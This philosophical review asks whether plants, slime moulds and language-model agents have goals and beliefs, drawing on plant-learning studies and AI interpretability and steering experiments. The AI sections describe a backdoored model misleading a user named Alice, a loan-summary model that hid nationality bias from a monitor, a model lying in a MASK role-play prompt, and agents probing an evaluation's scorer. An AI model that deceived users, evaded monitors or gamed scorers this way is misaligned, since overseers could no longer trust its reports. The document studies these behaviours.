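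Gagliano and colleagues seem right that the failed replication doesn't refute their claim. The plants in the replication grew little towards the light, so Markel's extra tests can't settle whether the fan disrupts that growth. But the claim still rests mainly on small groups of plants from one laboratory, and on control plants whose behaviour another researcher could not reproduce.

*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) offers some indirect support. It reports that after a single session combining ultrasound with drought, one stimulus could produce the gene activity that normally followed the other. To show that the plants had associated the two, experimenters need to compare them with plants that received both at separate times, since stress might make a plant more responsive to everything. Changes in gene activity also don't establish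 that the plant behaves differently.

Even if peas do learn that the fan predicts light, it doesn't follow that they want light or believe that growing in a certain direction will get it. The pigeon that pecked at a signal for food had learned what the signal predicted, but it kept going back to pecking even when pecking cancelled the food.

Gagliano's second experiment comes closest to changing the value of the light. Gagliano and colleagues trained some of the 83 seedlings at times that their daily temperature cycle marked as evening or night. Only 47% of the evening group and 20% of the night group then grew towards the fan. Gagliano and colleagues suggest that plants use what they have learned when light would normally be available, which is a little like a rat that stops pressing for food when it is full. But the controls in these groups also grew less reliably towards the last light,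 so the plants may have been less responsive in general, as a rat is when it is sleepy.

### Intentions in climbing peas

*Motor cognition in plants* (Bonato, Castiello and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that tracked pea tendrils in three dimensions, and draws the bolder conclusion that intentions guide their movements. As a pea grows, its tendrils sweep through the air in loops until they find something to climb. Plants near a pole changed direction and approached it. Their tendrils moved faster and opened wider for a thin pole than for a thick one, and made more small corrections near a thick pole. Given two poles, the plants preferred the thinner one. They did not respond in this way to a picture of a pole.

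The corrections are evidence of guidance, which was missing when Davidson's climber lost his grip, but a thermostat makes corrections too. In another experiment in the review, the experimenters lifted the pole so that it no longer reached the soil, and the plants could not find it or adjust to its thickness. The roots therefore seem to detect the pole, which may also be why a picture had no effect. Information must still get from the roots to the tendrils, but a chemical or electrical signal could carry it without representing the act of climbing.

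Bonato and colleagues also compared a pea plant growing alone beside a pole with two growing on either side of one. The plants approached the pole more slowly and cautiously when they had a neighbour, much as people move differently when they act with others, and the researchers attributed this to a "social intention". But in experiments with people, the experimenters can tell a participant what to do with an object and ask her about it afterwards. In the pea experiment, the only evidence for the social intention is the neighbour's presence and the change in movement that the intention is meant to explain. A neighbour's roots release chemicals and compete for nutrients, so its presence might change a plant's movements in many other ways.

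When two peas grew without a pole, one bent towards the other, which then wound its tendrils round the first. Bonato and colleagues describe this as a joint action with a shared goal. The behaviour helps both plants reach the light, but to show that they share a goal in any stronger sense, the researchers would need evidence that each plant represents the outcome, not just that their movements match.

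### Whether needs and weak intentionality amount to motives

In Pamela Lyon's *biogenic approach*, researchers start with what organisms need to survive and reproduce, and ask what cognition does for those organisms. She contrasts this with an *anthropogenic approach*, in which researchers start with human abilities, such as believing and planning, and look for them in other creatures. She thinks biologists need both. Sims describes two kinds of biogenic theory. One explains cognition as part of how an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature and energy supply within the limits it can survive. The other, *autopoietic theory*, explains it as part of how an organism continually produces itself and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings.

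Both theories make it easier to say whose purposes a plant's behaviour serves, because the needs are the plant's own. But the cuckoo example showed that an organism can have a need without a motive, and Adams objects to the biogenic approach because assessing an organism's needs doesn't require the kind of processing he counts as cognition.

Sims tries to connect the two approaches with a continuum of intentionality. At the weak end, processes inside an organism are about conditions that matter to an organism of its kind, and they direct its behaviour accordingly. Simple reflexes don't qualify, because the organism has to give up some stability now to be more stable later, as yeast does when it uses energy to make enzymes before it needs them, or as a person does when she cuts wood for the night's fire. Beliefs and desires are at the strong end, and they need not concern anything nearby or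 lead to any action. Someone who lives far from black widow spiders can believe they are poisonous, and the belief may not affect her behaviour until she visits Los Angeles. Sims sees no sharp boundary between the two ends, and thinks the strong kind evolved from the weak.

Sims also says that weak intentionality makes room for "a kind of primitive agency and motivation". Yeast that prepares for starvation has, on his account, a lasting expectation that its surroundings will be rich in nutrients, so it isn't only reacting to the sugar around it. When nutrients are likely to run low, the yeast acts to fulfil this expectation rather than revise it. The expectation therefore has the direction of fit of a desire, and it belongs to the yeast rather than to an engineer.

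But Sims's own account gives two reasons not to attribute motives to yeast. First, he says that at the weak end action always follows from content, so the same state both indicates that glucose is running out and starts enzyme production. Unlike a motive, this state can't lead to different actions when combined with different beliefs. Second, the expectation belongs to the whole organism and seems to be present all the time, so it can't explain why the yeast began making enzymes at noon and not an hour earlier, when only the glucose was different. On Sims's account, yeast has needs of its own and perhaps a simple state that can be wrong, but nothing yet that explains its behaviour as a desire would.

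### Why study plants if they might not think

Colaço thinks plant research is valuable whether or not plants are cognitive, and treats the broader definitions of cognition, including Lyon's, as hypotheses. Each definition groups together things that researchers might not otherwise have compared, such as a rat in a maze and a root in a pot. Researchers may find that these things work alike, or that the definition grouped the wrong things. Lee, in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, similarly recommends replacing the question of whether plants are cognitive with many smaller questions about particular abilities and the mechanisms behind them. Experiments seem more useful for answering these questions than for deciding how to use the word "cognition".

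Two recent works show how much depends on what "cognition" means. Florka's (2025) master's thesis, *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, argues that plants have a basic kind of agency but no cognition, because they lack representations and the structures that support cognition in animals. Rosciglione's (2026) *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* allows for minimal plant cognition, which requires an organism to combine several signals according to context, select flexibly between responses, use information that outlasts the stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response link can't describe. But it denies that the evidence shows conscious, representational or deliberative abilities in plants. A person could accept both descriptions of a pea plant and still not know whether to call it cognitive.

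### The verdicts, and what would change them

Single rules explain leaf folding and the swimming of *E. coli*. They may also explain why some roots avoid salt and others switch between pots. *Potentilla* is the best candidate for an explanation in terms of a goal. To test the single-rule explanation of the pea roots, an experimenter could leave the nutrient supply in each pot unchanged and give the plant extra nutrients through a third group of roots. If each root responds only to its own soil, the balance of growth between the two original pots should stay the same. If the plant shifted its growth to the constant pot, the purely local rule would be wrong, although a chemical signal of the plant's overall state might still explain the change.

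**Representation.** On Millikan's theory, *Lavatera* and yeast plausibly have states that can be false, and the slime mould might too. Sterelny requires that an organism use such a state for more than one purpose, and nobody has shown that any of the three does. An experimenter could test this in slime moulds by training them with regular cold spells and then giving some of them a warm, damp refuge. If those moved into the refuge shortly before a cold spell was due, while the others slowed down, the same timing would be controlling two different kinds of behaviour.

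No organism considered here has passed the test for having a belief and a desire together, and it remains uncertain whether peas can learn even the association that a devaluation experiment would need. Gagliano's and Markel's groups could first repeat the original study together, with blind scoring and enough plants to rule out random growth. If the peas learned, the groups could make one signal predict light and another predict water, give the plants plenty of water, and see whether they stopped responding to the water signal but still responded to the light signal. To find out whether a pea also learns the effects of its own growth, they could make the light move away whenever the shoot bent towards it and come nearer when it bent away. Hershberger's chicks failed to learn to move away from food in a similar arrangement.

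Plants, slime moulds and bacteria have needs that don't come from a designer, but there is no good evidence that they represent the outcomes that would satisfy those needs. Climbing peas would be a reasonable place to look for such evidence. Physiologists would have to find a state in the plant that represents having a support, and show that it guides the tendrils along a new route when something blocks the old one. If a single change to that state ended the plant's attempts by every route, while leaving it able to move, there would be a serious case that the plant had wanted to climb.

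## Judging language models and AI agents

Language models will readily say that they want to help. In one way, this makes them harder to judge than a climbing pea plant, because the models learned to produce such sentences from an enormous amount of writing by people who had wants and described them.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains how these systems work. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further, for example to produce answers that human raters prefer. If a story says that a man has drunk nothing all day and is walking towards the kitchen, a good model will assign a high probability to words that describe him pouring some water. It can do this using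 what it has learned about thirsty people, without being thirsty itself.

### Why a model's own statements are weak evidence

Descartes thought that using words appropriately in all sorts of circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently, machines couldn't do this well enough to test his view seriously. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that language models have broken the practical link between speaking well and having a mind. They use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, as people see faces in clouds. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that relied on superficial cues, gave users this impression. Freire and colleagues conclude that a strong impression of a mind can rest on weak evidence, not that everyone who attributes mental states to a machine is mistaken.

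Thirst is usually the best explanation of why a person says she is thirsty, but a model's training explains why it says it wants to help, whether or not it wants anything. If a model with a desire to help would say so 95% of the time, and a model trained on the same text but without the desire would say so just as often, then hearing the statement would not change the odds that a model has the desire.

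A model's denials are no more reliable, because training also shapes what it says about itself. In one experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), a model wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences. In the same turn, it used a tool to remove a change that the experimenters had made to its internal state.

It also matters which system we are judging. Lin distinguishes a trained model from the product a company builds around it, which may add instructions, tools and a separate memory. One model can therefore be part of many systems. Someone might reasonably deny that a model has goals and still attribute goals to an agent that uses the model to plan.

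### The party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is the *language agents* that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file of English sentences that records its background, goals and observations. A program passes the most relevant sentences to a language model, which draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The plan determines what the agent does, and the agent can revise it as things happen.

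One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories of belief and desire to this behaviour:

- If beliefs and desires are dispositions to act, the agent has them, because it is disposed to do what would bring about a successful party if its information were correct.
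- If having them means being interpretable as a rational agent, it qualifies again, since little besides the party would connect its many conversations.
- If they are inner representations, the sentences in the file are good candidates. They can be true or false, and they help to cause what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agents' language of thought is English.

They acknowledge some exceptions. Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the profile of a belief, so an agent without experiences would be a borderline believer at best. If desire requires a tendency to feel pleasure, an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Some philosophers define mental states by the roles psychologists find they play in humans, and the agents may be built too differently to have such states.

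The argument about representation is the most striking, because it avoids Fred Adams's objection to beliefs in plants. He finds nothing in a plant that could represent a room as getting warmer without also representing its molecules as moving faster. An English sentence can represent one without the other. But on Searle's view, a sentence has only derived intentionality, and the sentences in the agent's file get their meaning from how people use English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the agent itself uses the sentences to guide its behaviour. That answer is more convincing the more kinds of behaviour a sentence controls. An experimenter could change the party's address in the file and check whether the agent altered its invitations, its own route and its replies to questions.

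Even if the agent passed, we would not know whether it wanted the party. The language model might be predicting what a person with that goal would do next, as it would for a character in a novel.

### Whether a goal predicts more than a rule

A programmer may notice that an AI assistant keeps writing commands for software she doesn't use. She concludes that the assistant thinks she uses that software. When she corrects it, the commands improve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a similar example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* to show that talking about a model's beliefs can be useful. An explanation in terms of billions of numerical weights would not help the programmer.

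List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that this usefulness is evidence of agency. For Dennett, being reliably predictable as a rational agent is what makes something a believer. List treats this predictability as a sign of beliefs and desires that the system really has, much as a driving licence is a sign of the ability to drive but not the ability itself. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains so much of what physical objects do.

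List also answers the objection that an AI system is only running an algorithm. People are made of cells that follow the laws of physics and chemistry, and we still explain how they vote by their beliefs and preferences. For List, a system controls an action if its goal makes the right difference to it, meaning that the system would not act that way without the goal and would do so with the goal in other similar circumstances. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, can choose between alternatives, and controls its actions in this way. He sets out these criteria without claiming to have settled whether any current system meets them.

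It seems better to treat the usefulness of describing a system as having goals as evidence that it has them, not as the definition of having them, because a useful description can still be wrong. "It wants to win" predicts AlphaGo's play very well, but its policy network might only have learned which moves suit which positions. Language models call for further caution because they learned from text by people who pursued goals, so their output would tend to resemble the pursuit of a goal even if they had none. We can distinguish pursuing a goal from copying familiar behaviour only when the system has to do something that copying wouldn't produce.

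Some behaviour that looks strategic clearly follows a rule. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model misleads Alice, but we don't need to suppose it is trying to make her believe anything. They compare this to an opossum playing dead, and contrast it with a poker player who bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will conclude.

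Smith and colleagues find another case harder to classify. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from those countries more critically. It might have been planning to get round the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow. Researchers could investigate by telling the model that the monitor was no longer running. If the model had been planning, it would then have less reason to disguise the bias, whereas a habit might continue unchanged.

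Persistence might also distinguish a goal from a rule. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which a model has to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower collapses when it reaches a certain height. The model can give up or start again. In another task, it can keep taking measurements to improve its estimate of a height, although each one helps less than the last. A model that takes many measurements may be strongly committed to an accurate answer, or it may be stuck repeating the same output, as language models sometimes are. We can't tell which from the number of measurements. Persistence alone doesn't establish a goal, since the overtrained rats also kept pressing a lever for pellets they disliked.

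### Changing what a model represents

Researchers can read and alter any number inside a language model whose weights are public, whereas they can't observe a rat's beliefs directly. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used this access in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* to test whether belief-like states affect the answers of two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B.

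They gave the models questions along with false claims, such as that the artist George Auriol worked in London (he worked in Paris). While a model reasoned about its answer, they copied its internal state at many points and inserted each copy into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the copied state as representing Paris. To score which answer was dominant, they subtracted the share of states that represented the false answer from the share that represented the true one.

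Gemma's median score was 0.45 with no false claim and fell to −0.35 when the prompt asserted the false answer. Llama's fell from 0.61 to 0.21, so the true answer usually remained dominant in Llama. Mentioning the false answer without asserting it had a much smaller effect, reducing Gemma's score to 0.34 and Llama's to 0.49. The states therefore depended on more than the presence of a word. The source of the claim also mattered, since an encyclopedia shifted the states further than an anonymous Reddit post.

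The experimenters then took a state that represented the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it to the model's later states, stopping before the final answer. They counted the intervention as a success if it moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction. On factual questions, they succeeded in 85.4% of cases in Gemma when they tried to strengthen the false answer and 66.7% when they tried to strengthen the true one. In Llama, the figures were 75.5% and 83.3%. Chance would give 50%. On a second task, in which the models had to work out what a pronoun referred to, the rates were between 67.3% and 82.6%.

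An intervention could count as a success without changing the model's answer. If it reduced a model's preference for Paris over London from 4 units to 3.9, it succeeded, even though the model would still answer Paris. The results show that these states influence the answer, but not how often altering one would produce a different answer.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports two ways experimenters tried to change a model's action by altering its internal state as it reasoned. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action moved the model to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of equal strength. Replacing the whole internal state across 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another run switched the model to that run's action in 20.8% of cases.

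These figures don't contradict those of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, because it is easier to shift a preference slightly than to reverse a choice. The failure of the targeted pattern is hard to interpret. The experimenters may have chosen the wrong pattern, and nobody has found one that reliably steers this model, which would show that the method works. Replacing the whole state was more effective, but it may have changed much besides any belief.

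Even a state that controlled every answer might not be a belief. The method of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues detects whether a state can lead the model to write "Paris", but a person who is only wondering whether it was Paris also has Paris in mind. A belief should also have uses besides producing one answer, and there is some evidence that this kind of state also affects what a model reports about itself. The experimenters showed the models 30 questions, each labelled with how dominant an answer had been inside the model, and asked them to label new questions. On factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the experimenters inserted a state representing the false answer into Gemma, it labelled that answer as highly dominant 47% of the time, up from 17%.

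A harder test would use a task with several steps. If experimenters altered an AI travel agent's representation of where a conference was, without changing any text, the agent should book a different flight, choose a different hotel and convert the budget into a different currency.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

The devaluation test for rats has an equivalent for language models. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes training an agent by rewarding its actions, then making one of the rewards worthless. The experimenter could either reduce that reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing the change, or tell the agent that the reward is now worthless.

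Telling the agent is the weaker test because a language model has probably learned from its training text that sensible people stop working for worthless things, and it could give the right response by continuing a story about such a person. According to the proposal, any result from behaviour alone has a similar difficulty, since a system can solve a simple task in many ways. The proposal therefore relies on interventions inside the agent to distinguish between them. The same problem affects a 2024 experiment that Berg and Kaiser mention, in which several models gave up points to avoid pain that existed only in the prompt, and did so more as the described pain got worse.

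Berg and Kaiser tried to change the value of something without putting the change into words. They averaged a model's internal activity as it processed passages about states such as contentment and relief, then subtracted the average for passages about states such as distress and dread. In a technique researchers call *steering*, adding this difference to the model's activity makes its writing more positive, and subtracting it makes the writing more negative.

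The model then visited two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser steered it during its visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked where it would like to continue. The more positive the steering was, the more strongly the model favoured the steered zone. But it could have been choosing from its own cheerful descriptions of that zone.

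In a second version, the model therefore wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it reprocess the finished text, and steered it only during the passages about one zone. The words were identical in every condition, and only the *cache* differed, the stored results of earlier processing that a model uses when it continues a text. The steering still affected the choice in five of the seven models. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects. When the models were asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed, as it should if the cache had recorded something good or bad about the zone.

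This is better evidence than a model's statements, since no visible word could have revealed the answer. It's less clear that the models were acting on something that mattered to them. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person named Maya made them. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. It also affected the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The steering seems to have given the zone something like a good or bad reputation, which the model then used whoever was choosing.

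In another experiment, one of the models, OLMo-2-32B, could use a tool to remove steering that the experimenters had imposed. It did so on about 35% of turns when the steering was strongly negative, but on only 4–5% when it was positive and about 7% when it was random. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than a model with no steering imposed. If an animal left a place where it had felt bad, we would have some reason to think it wanted to leave. However, this experiment did not hold the text constant. Negative steering makes a model write that things are going badly, and in ordinary writing people who say this often try to fix the problem.

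None of these experiments is a full devaluation test, because the models did not first learn an action that produced the outcome. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) suggests a procedure that comes closer. Experimenters would apply positive steering whenever a model reached "Gold" in a maze and negative steering whenever it reached "Mold". They would then swap the steering and see whether the model came to prefer Mold. A change in preference would show that the model learns from steering, but a system that stored a single value for each option could also pass, because it would encounter the new consequences directly.

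To rule this out, experimenters could first teach a model that one door leads to Zone K7 and another to Zone M2. Away from the doors, they could then use steering to make K7 worse without changing the text. If the model chose the door to M2 the next time it faced the doors, it would have combined what it knew about them with K7's new value, as the rats did with levers and pellets.

### Ward's definition of intention

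An agent can value an outcome without having acted to bring it about. In a 2024 paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a way to tell whether an agent intended an outcome. Roughly, it did if, had the outcome been guaranteed some other way, the agent would no longer have had a reason to prefer its action to some alternative.

Suppose a program controls the heating in a house. It assigns a value of 10 to a warm room at seven o'clock and a value of −3 to running the boiler. The boiler's noise wakes the cat, but the program assigns no value, positive or negative, to waking it.

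| Situation | Value of running the boiler | Value of leaving it off |
|---|---|---|
| The room will be warm only if the boiler runs | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |
| The room will be warm anyway | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 |
| The cat will be awake anyway | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |

The program runs the boiler in the first situation. If the room were going to be warm anyway, it would leave the boiler off, so it runs the boiler with the intention of warming the room. If the cat were going to be awake anyway, it would still run the boiler, so it does not intend to wake the cat. The definition gives the same result as common sense and separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Unlike Anscombe's test, it does not require asking the agent "Why?"

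But a thermostat that would leave the boiler off in a warm room shows the same pattern. Ward and his co-authors assume an agent that chooses between actions by their consequences, and their definition identifies which of those consequences it intends. The definition can't show that a system was choosing for the sake of anything if we apply it to behaviour alone.

A later paper, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025), adds a condition that the thermostat fails. To the extent that a system is an agent, it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program has a coherent goal but only in one narrow environment. Language models cope with a far wider range of tasks, but small and irrelevant features of a prompt can change what they do. Ward finds the evidence surprisingly inconclusive on whether current systems meet his conditions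 for personhood, which include agency.

Applying the 2024 definition to a language model also poses a practical difficulty. The easiest way to guarantee an outcome is to say in the prompt that it will happen whatever the model does. But adding this statement may affect the model in ways other than informing it about the outcome.

### Stable goals and played roles

Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a set of tests for whether models lie. The prompt tells a model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, that there has been an incident there, and that the President is asking whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. This looks like a lie if the model took itself to be talking to the President, but like fiction if it took itself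 to be writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether prompts like this were likely to occur in real use, most found them much less plausible than real users' prompts.

A different prompt seemed to change what Gemini believed. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, it kept identifying itself as Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. After the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen also lacked the same lasting effect. They conclude that a model may sincerely say something false because the prompt has changed its belief.

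These results make it hard to apply the method that works for animals. Biologists have a good idea of what most animals want, such as food and safety, so they can often infer what an animal believes from what it does. With a language model, we are uncertain about both the belief and the desire. A false answer could come from a wish to deceive, a mistaken belief, or an attempt to play the part that seemed to fit the prompt.

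Smith and colleagues argue that a language model's apparent beliefs vary so much with the context that we often can't tell which ones to attribute to it. They accept something close to Dennett's view of belief, and they don't claim that language models have no beliefs.

List considers the stronger conclusion that a model which gives inconsistent answers to different users has no beliefs at all. His reply draws on Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that tracking the truth is often useful for predicting text. A model might therefore develop belief-like states even though its developers trained it only to predict tokens. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found states in language models that encode the locations of places and the dates of events. These states changed little when the wording of the prompt changed.

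This reply works well for beliefs but less well for desires. Because all writers live in the same world, a single representation of it helps a model predict what almost anyone writes about Paris. But the people who wrote the training text wanted different and incompatible things. To predict their words, a model has to represent many goals, but it doesn't have to adopt any of them. Later training might give it a more settled goal, such as being helpful, so we should look for one there.

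Actions can provide evidence that conversation doesn't. In a conversation, a model only produces words, so if it says two incompatible things, there may be no conduct to show which it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools, since what these agents do can conflict with what they say. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents involved in an incident at Hugging Face seemed primarily motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked. METR based this judgement on an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

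An agent's written reasoning is better evidence than a general statement about what it wants, because the reasoning comes before particular actions and we can check whether they follow from it. Smith and colleagues think that current models struggle to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning, but they note that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. If an agent writes that it needs to understand a scorer, an investigator could give it information about the scorer and see whether it stops looking. This test applies Ward's counterfactual to an actual agent, but it doesn't show whether the goal was part of a role the agent was playing.

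A role can also have real effects. An actor playing a thief doesn't actually steal anything, but an agent playing one might if it has access to a bank account. Whether the agent's goal is played or genuine may not matter much to someone deciding whether to give it that access. The difference matters more for predicting what the agent will do when the role ends.

### Where the goals come from

The agent in Smallville planned a party because somebody had written that goal into its file. Human desires have an outside source too, so the goal's origin doesn't settle whether it is the agent's own or whether the agent serves someone else's purpose, as a car's navigation device does. We could learn more by deleting the goal from the file halfway through the preparations. If the agent stopped planning, the language model would seem to have been following an instruction. If the agent kept planning,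 it might have acquired a goal of its own, but it might also be inferring from its earlier plans that the character was organising a party.

Some philosophers think that no such experiment could succeed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an *enactivist* view that an agent must maintain a boundary between itself and its surroundings, have standards that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate how it interacts with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current language models are not agents. Their conclusion follows from the conditions, but a bacterium may well meet them, and having needs of one's own isn't the same as having motives. A system without such needs might still represent a goal and act on it.

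On Dretske's account, the system's own learning matters more. Berg and Kaiser examined OLMo-2-32B at four stages of its training. The pattern that distinguishes positive from negative passages was present once the model had learned to predict text, and it changed very little afterwards. At first it had almost no effect on which zone the model chose. The effect appeared mainly during *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. Training seems to have given an existing state a new influence over behaviour, as happened with the light-detecting state in Dretske's rat.

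Butlin's objection to Dretske also applies here. Like AlexNet's training on labelled pictures, preference optimisation teaches a model which responses are better without requiring it to act and experience the consequences. The last stage of OLMo's training did use reinforcement learning, but steering had a slightly smaller effect after that stage. If models have acquired goals from the consequences of their own actions, the best place to find those goals is in agents trained over long series of actions. Experimenters could compare the same agent before and after that training, with no goal in the prompt, to see which outcomes it had begun to pursue.
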